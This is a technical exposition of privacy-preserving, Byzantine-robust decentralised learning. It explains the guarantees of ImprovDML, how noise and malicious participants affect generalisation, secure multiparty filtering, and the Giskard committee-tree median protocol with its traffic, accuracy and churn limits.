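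The guarantee requires the number of malicious neighbours to be less than

$$\frac{\text{number of neighbours}}{d+1}.$$

A node can tolerate almost half of its neighbours being malicious when there is one parameter, but with a million parameters it needs more than a million neighbours to tolerate a single malicious one. The worst-case computing time also grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

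Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 simulated robots, one of them malicious, that learned to classify points in a square. With the same amount of noise, it was more accurate than the best method from Ye and colleagues. The robots' neural network had two inputs, four hidden units and one output, which makes 17 parameters with the usual constant terms. For the guarantee to hold, a robot with one malicious neighbour would need at least 19 neighbours, but there were only 13 other robots. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover this test unless the robots merged the parameters in smaller groups.

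ImprovDML also measures privacy with concentrated geo-privacy instead of ordinary differential privacy. Differential privacy limits how well an observer can distinguish any two values of a record, while concentrated geo-privacy lets that limit weaken with the square of the distance between the values. For the noise in the robot test, differential privacy gives $\varepsilon=865$, which is practically no protection, and geo-privacy gives 1.45. The change of unit adds no protection, so for two points in opposite corners of the square, the geo-privacy guarantee converts back to an $\varepsilon$ of roughly 900. The guarantee is much stronger for points close together, so it suits data where only the exact value needs to be hidden.

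The noise stopped a gradient inversion attack on one randomly chosen data point. In the convergence bound, noise and heterogeneity both leave an error floor.

### When more noise improves generalisation

Noise usually reduces a model's generalisation error, the gap between its error on new examples and on its training data, because it stops the model from relying heavily on single records. In July 2026, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues showed in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* that, with malicious participants and a robust rule, increasing the noise first worsens generalisation and then improves it.

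Their proof uses a two-phase attack. The malicious participants first avoid notice while they use membership inference to find out whether an honest participant's data contains a particular record. They then send updates that depend on the answer, which makes the final model depend strongly on that record. A little noise helps them because it spreads out the honest updates, so malicious updates can deviate further without standing out. With enough noise, membership inference fails and the attack no longer works.

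| | Weak privacy, little noise | Strong privacy, much noise |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of adding noise | Generalisation error grows in proportion to the noise | Generalisation error shrinks toward zero |
| Reason | Attackers can hide among noisier updates | Attackers can no longer detect single records |

The result applies when the server uses SMEA, each participant adds noise, and the losses have no separate local minima. Experiments with seven participants, usually one of them malicious, showed the same pattern on synthetic data and handwritten digits. A neural network trained on photographs, a case the theory doesn't cover, showed a similar pattern that was harder to interpret.

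The trade-off in the lower bound still applies under strong noise, because the bound concerns error on the training data. A model that has learned nothing has zero generalisation error, since it performs equally badly on training examples and new ones. Boudou and colleagues note that practical privacy settings usually fall in the range where more noise makes generalisation worse.

### Filtering models under encryption

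Cryptography can hide the models while a group of nodes applies the filter. In secure multiparty computation, the nodes hold secret shares of each model, calculate on the shares and reveal only the result. The nodes can add shared values without communicating, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them.

Suppose the nodes hold shares of 3 and 4. They also prepare shares of two random numbers, say 5 and 2, and of their product, 10. They subtract the random numbers from the secret ones and reveal the differences, $3-5=-2$ and $4-2=2$, which say nothing about 3 and 4 to anyone who doesn't know the random numbers. The product is then

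$$10+5\cdot2+2\cdot(-2)+(-2)\cdot2=12 ,$$

which the nodes can calculate on shares without learning any of the secret values. Comparing the directions of two models with a million parameters takes a million such multiplications, followed by square roots, divisions and comparisons, which are more expensive still.

SecureDL, the protocol by Ghavamipour and colleagues, performs these calculations among the nodes themselves. It excludes updates that point in a suspicious direction, scales the rest to the same length and reveals only their combination. In tests, it remained effective when 80% of the nodes were malicious. Its secret sharing requires a share from every participant, so one node dropping out can block the result.

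Other designs give the work to fewer machines. Franzese, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning*, developed a general method for running compatible robust rules between peers when any participant may deviate from the protocol. *SLVR* (2025) uses a group of computing parties to check models and stays secure if fewer than half of them are corrupt. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025) uses two servers. The first holds the masked gradients and encrypted masks, and the second holds the key. The second server learns each gradient's length and its similarity to a reference direction, but not the gradient itself. If the servers colluded, they could remove the masks.

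*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) compares these and other approaches. In SecureDL, every node communicates with every other, and its filter has no formal robustness guarantee. The design by Franzese and colleagues relies on one committee, whose members do more work as the network grows. Neither adds noise to the result, so the merged model can still leak data.

Some older federated systems avoid encrypted filtering by securely averaging small groups and then comparing the unencrypted group averages. If 20% of participants are malicious, only 33% of random groups of five contain no attacker, so most of the averages that the filter compares are corrupt. With groups of two, 64% contain no attacker, but secure aggregation cannot protect an average of only two participants.

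### Finding a median by counting

Giskard, a protocol Touat and colleagues presented in June 2026, avoids most encrypted comparisons. It finds the median of each parameter by repeatedly asking every node whether its value is at or below a public threshold. Each node makes this comparison itself and answers 1 for yes or 0 for no, so the encrypted computation only has to check and count the answers.

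Suppose seven honest nodes hold −0.6, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and two malicious nodes always answer 0. If a majority of the nine nodes (at least five) answer yes, the search continues below the threshold. Otherwise, it continues above the threshold.

| Count | Current range | Threshold | Yes answers | Next range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 to 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 to 0.5 |
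| 3 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.375 | 5 | 0.25 to 0.375 |

Each count halves the range, so narrowing it from 2 to 1/1024 takes $\log_2(2\cdot1024)=11$ counts. The nodes process all parameters in parallel. In this example, the search ends near 0.3 instead of the honest median, 0.2. If the malicious nodes always answered 1, it would end near 0.1. No combination of their answers can push the result below 0.1 or above 0.3.

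The nodes count the answers through a tree of committees:

1. Each node splits its answers into secret shares and sends them to the committee responsible for it.
2. The committee checks that every answer $b$ satisfies $b(1-b)=0$, which is true only for 0 and 1. It replaces invalid answers with 0 and adds up the rest, without learning any of them.
3. Committees pass fresh shares of their sums up the tree.
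4. The committee at the top adds noise that its members generate jointly, reveals the noisy count and sends the next threshold back down.

Nobody sees an individual model or even an exact count, and the noise provides node-level differential privacy. For one parameter and 11 counts, a guarantee of about $\varepsilon=5.3$ requires noise with a standard deviation of 3.3 votes per count. For a million parameters, the same total guarantee requires a standard deviation of about 3,300 votes per count, which is a third of a network of 10,000 nodes but only 0.3% of a network of a million. The required noise grows further with every training round.

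### Why the committees limit the tolerance

The median search alone could tolerate almost half the nodes being malicious, but Giskard tolerates fewer than a quarter, because each committee's calculations only work if more than three quarters of its members are honest. At setup, the nodes agree on a random seed that determines the committees, and they reuse the same tree in later rounds.

The required committee size grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes, but depends strongly on the share of nodes that are malicious. By a standard estimate, keeping the chance of a corrupt committee below one in a trillion takes about 300 members if 10% of nodes are malicious, and more than 3,000 if 20% are.

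Touat and colleagues compared Giskard with two other ways to run the same median search: one committee for the whole network, and all nodes communicating with one another. They implemented the cryptographic steps, counted the data each step sends and calculated the traffic for up to a million participants. The next table gives the traffic of the busiest node in a network of a million nodes.

| Malicious nodes | Giskard | One committee | Reduction |
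|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 146 GB | 45.3 TB | 310 times |
| 20% | 3.09 PB | 44.4 PB | 14 times |

The largest reduction, by a factor of 722, occurred with 1% malicious nodes. Giskard also scales well. With 10% malicious nodes, its busiest node handles 392 GB in a network of 1,000 and 1.99 TB in a network of a million, about five times as much. The same increase in network size multiplies the figure by about 572 with one committee and by about a billion with all-to-all communication. Giskard's total traffic is slightly higher than with one committee, because Giskard spreads the work across nodes instead of reducing it.

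These amounts are for finding the median of a single parameter with ten counts. Sending 1.99 TB over a 1 gigabit-per-second connection takes about 4.4 hours. Traffic is proportional to the number of parameters, so one merge of a model with 1,000 parameters would take about six months at that speed. Generating the noise securely accounts for 89.5% of the traffic at this share of malicious nodes, so it is the most obvious step to improve.

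### Accuracy under attack

Touat and colleagues tested accuracy separately, without encryption, because encryption doesn't change which median the search finds. In the first test, 25 of 100 nodes were malicious, one more than the full protocol allows. The malicious nodes knew every honest update and used inner-product manipulation. The table shows the best accuracy each rule reached without privacy noise.

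| Task and data | Giskard's median | Trimming | CAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, nearly even | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| Handwritten digits, very uneven | 18% | 47% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, nearly even | 57% | 48% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, moderately uneven | 21% | 26% | 59% |

Taking the median can discard what a minority of nodes has learned. If nine nodes leave a parameter at 0 and one honest node raises it to 1, the median stays at 0. In the very uneven digit test, almost half the nodes had at least 75% of their images from one class, and many useful updates therefore came from a minority. CAF handled this much better, but it requires too much computation to run under encryption.

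Adding noise reversed the comparison. In a second test, 24% of 11,850 nodes were malicious, and the nodes learned to recognise handwritten characters from moderately uneven data. The researchers added noise either to Giskard's counts or to each node's update before combining the updates with an ordinary median or CAF. At equal privacy levels, Giskard was the most accurate in 11 of 12 combinations of attack and privacy level.

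Against sign flipping, Giskard stayed near 91% at both privacy settings, about 56 percentage points above both alternatives at $\varepsilon=10$ but only 3 points above them at $\varepsilon=100$. Against inner-product manipulation at $\varepsilon=100$, it reached 63.1%, compared with 16.0% for CAF and 10% for the median with local noise. Even $\varepsilon=10$, the stricter setting, gives a weak formal privacy guarantee. The test therefore supports adding noise after the filter, but not the idea that strong privacy has little effect on performance.

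### What the committee tree takes away from gossip

Gossip learning lets a node merge a model whenever one arrives, but Giskard requires all nodes to answer the same query in the same round, and messages must arrive within a known time. After 11 counts, every node receives the same merged model, as it would from a federated server.

Churn is a serious problem for this design. If a node's answer doesn't arrive, its committee records 0, the answer an attacker would give to push the median up. A missing committee member also uses up part of that committee's tolerance. Most phones in the recordings by Hegedűs and colleagues were offline at any moment, so a fixed tree containing all of them could not work. A network could build a tree from the phones currently online, but it would have to repeat the setup as phones left.

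Giskard also needs authenticated identities, because an attacker could otherwise create enough fake nodes (a Sybil attack) to exceed any limit on the share of malicious nodes. Its security proof also assumes that the attacker chooses which nodes to corrupt before the protocol starts. In a network of a million nodes with committees of 300, an attacker that could choose later could break the guarantee by corrupting only 75 members of the top committee, instead of 250,000 nodes. Ordinary gossip has no committee to target, but it also has no comparable guarantee.

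### Four costs that are easy to confuse

A claim that a defence is "efficient" can refer to training rounds, messages, waiting time or final accuracy. The first three combine roughly as

$$\text{training time}\approx R\left(c+s\,\ell+\frac{B}{b}\right).$$

Here $R$ is the number of training rounds needed to reach a target accuracy, $c$ is the computing time per round, $s$ is the number of messages that must be sent one after another, and $\ell$ is the delay per message. $B$ is the amount of data the busiest node must transfer, and $b$ is its bandwidth.

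The number of training rounds measures how much progress each merge makes. In the experiments by de Vos and colleagues, the fully connected network needed fewer rounds than the sparse one but more traffic, so either could look faster, depending on whether speed is measured in rounds or traffic. Clipping adds no traffic to a round but can increase the number of rounds.

The communication load depends on both the number of messages and their size. Shatter, for example, increases the number of messages much more than the total amount of data. The extra messages matter little on a fast network but more on phones, where each transmission has a fixed overhead. Measuring only total traffic can also miss an overloaded node, as the comparison between Giskard and a single committee shows.

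Waiting time depends on which messages can travel at the same time. In a Giskard tree with three levels, each count must go up three levels and the next threshold must come back down, which takes six messages in sequence. At half a second per message, 11 counts take at least 33 seconds, even if the messages are tiny and the checks take no time. An ordinary push of a million-parameter model over a 1 gigabit per second connection takes about half a second in total. Secure aggregation causes the same kind of delay as Giskard.

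**Final accuracy** determines whether $R$ is finite. Local noise needs no extra messages and almost no waiting, so it appears to do well on the first three measures. But if noise or a robust rule leaves an error floor above the target, the model will never reach the target, however many rounds it runs. Comparing defences after a fixed number of rounds can hide whether each will reach the target, because a slow defence may still be improving when a fast one has already stopped.

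Touat and colleagues measured accuracy in unencrypted simulations with up to 11,850 nodes, and calculated traffic and waiting time for one parameter in networks of up to a million nodes. Multiplying these results would give only a rough estimate of how long a complete training run would take. Measuring that time directly would require running the encrypted protocol on a whole model, with nodes joining and leaving, until the model reached a stated accuracy.
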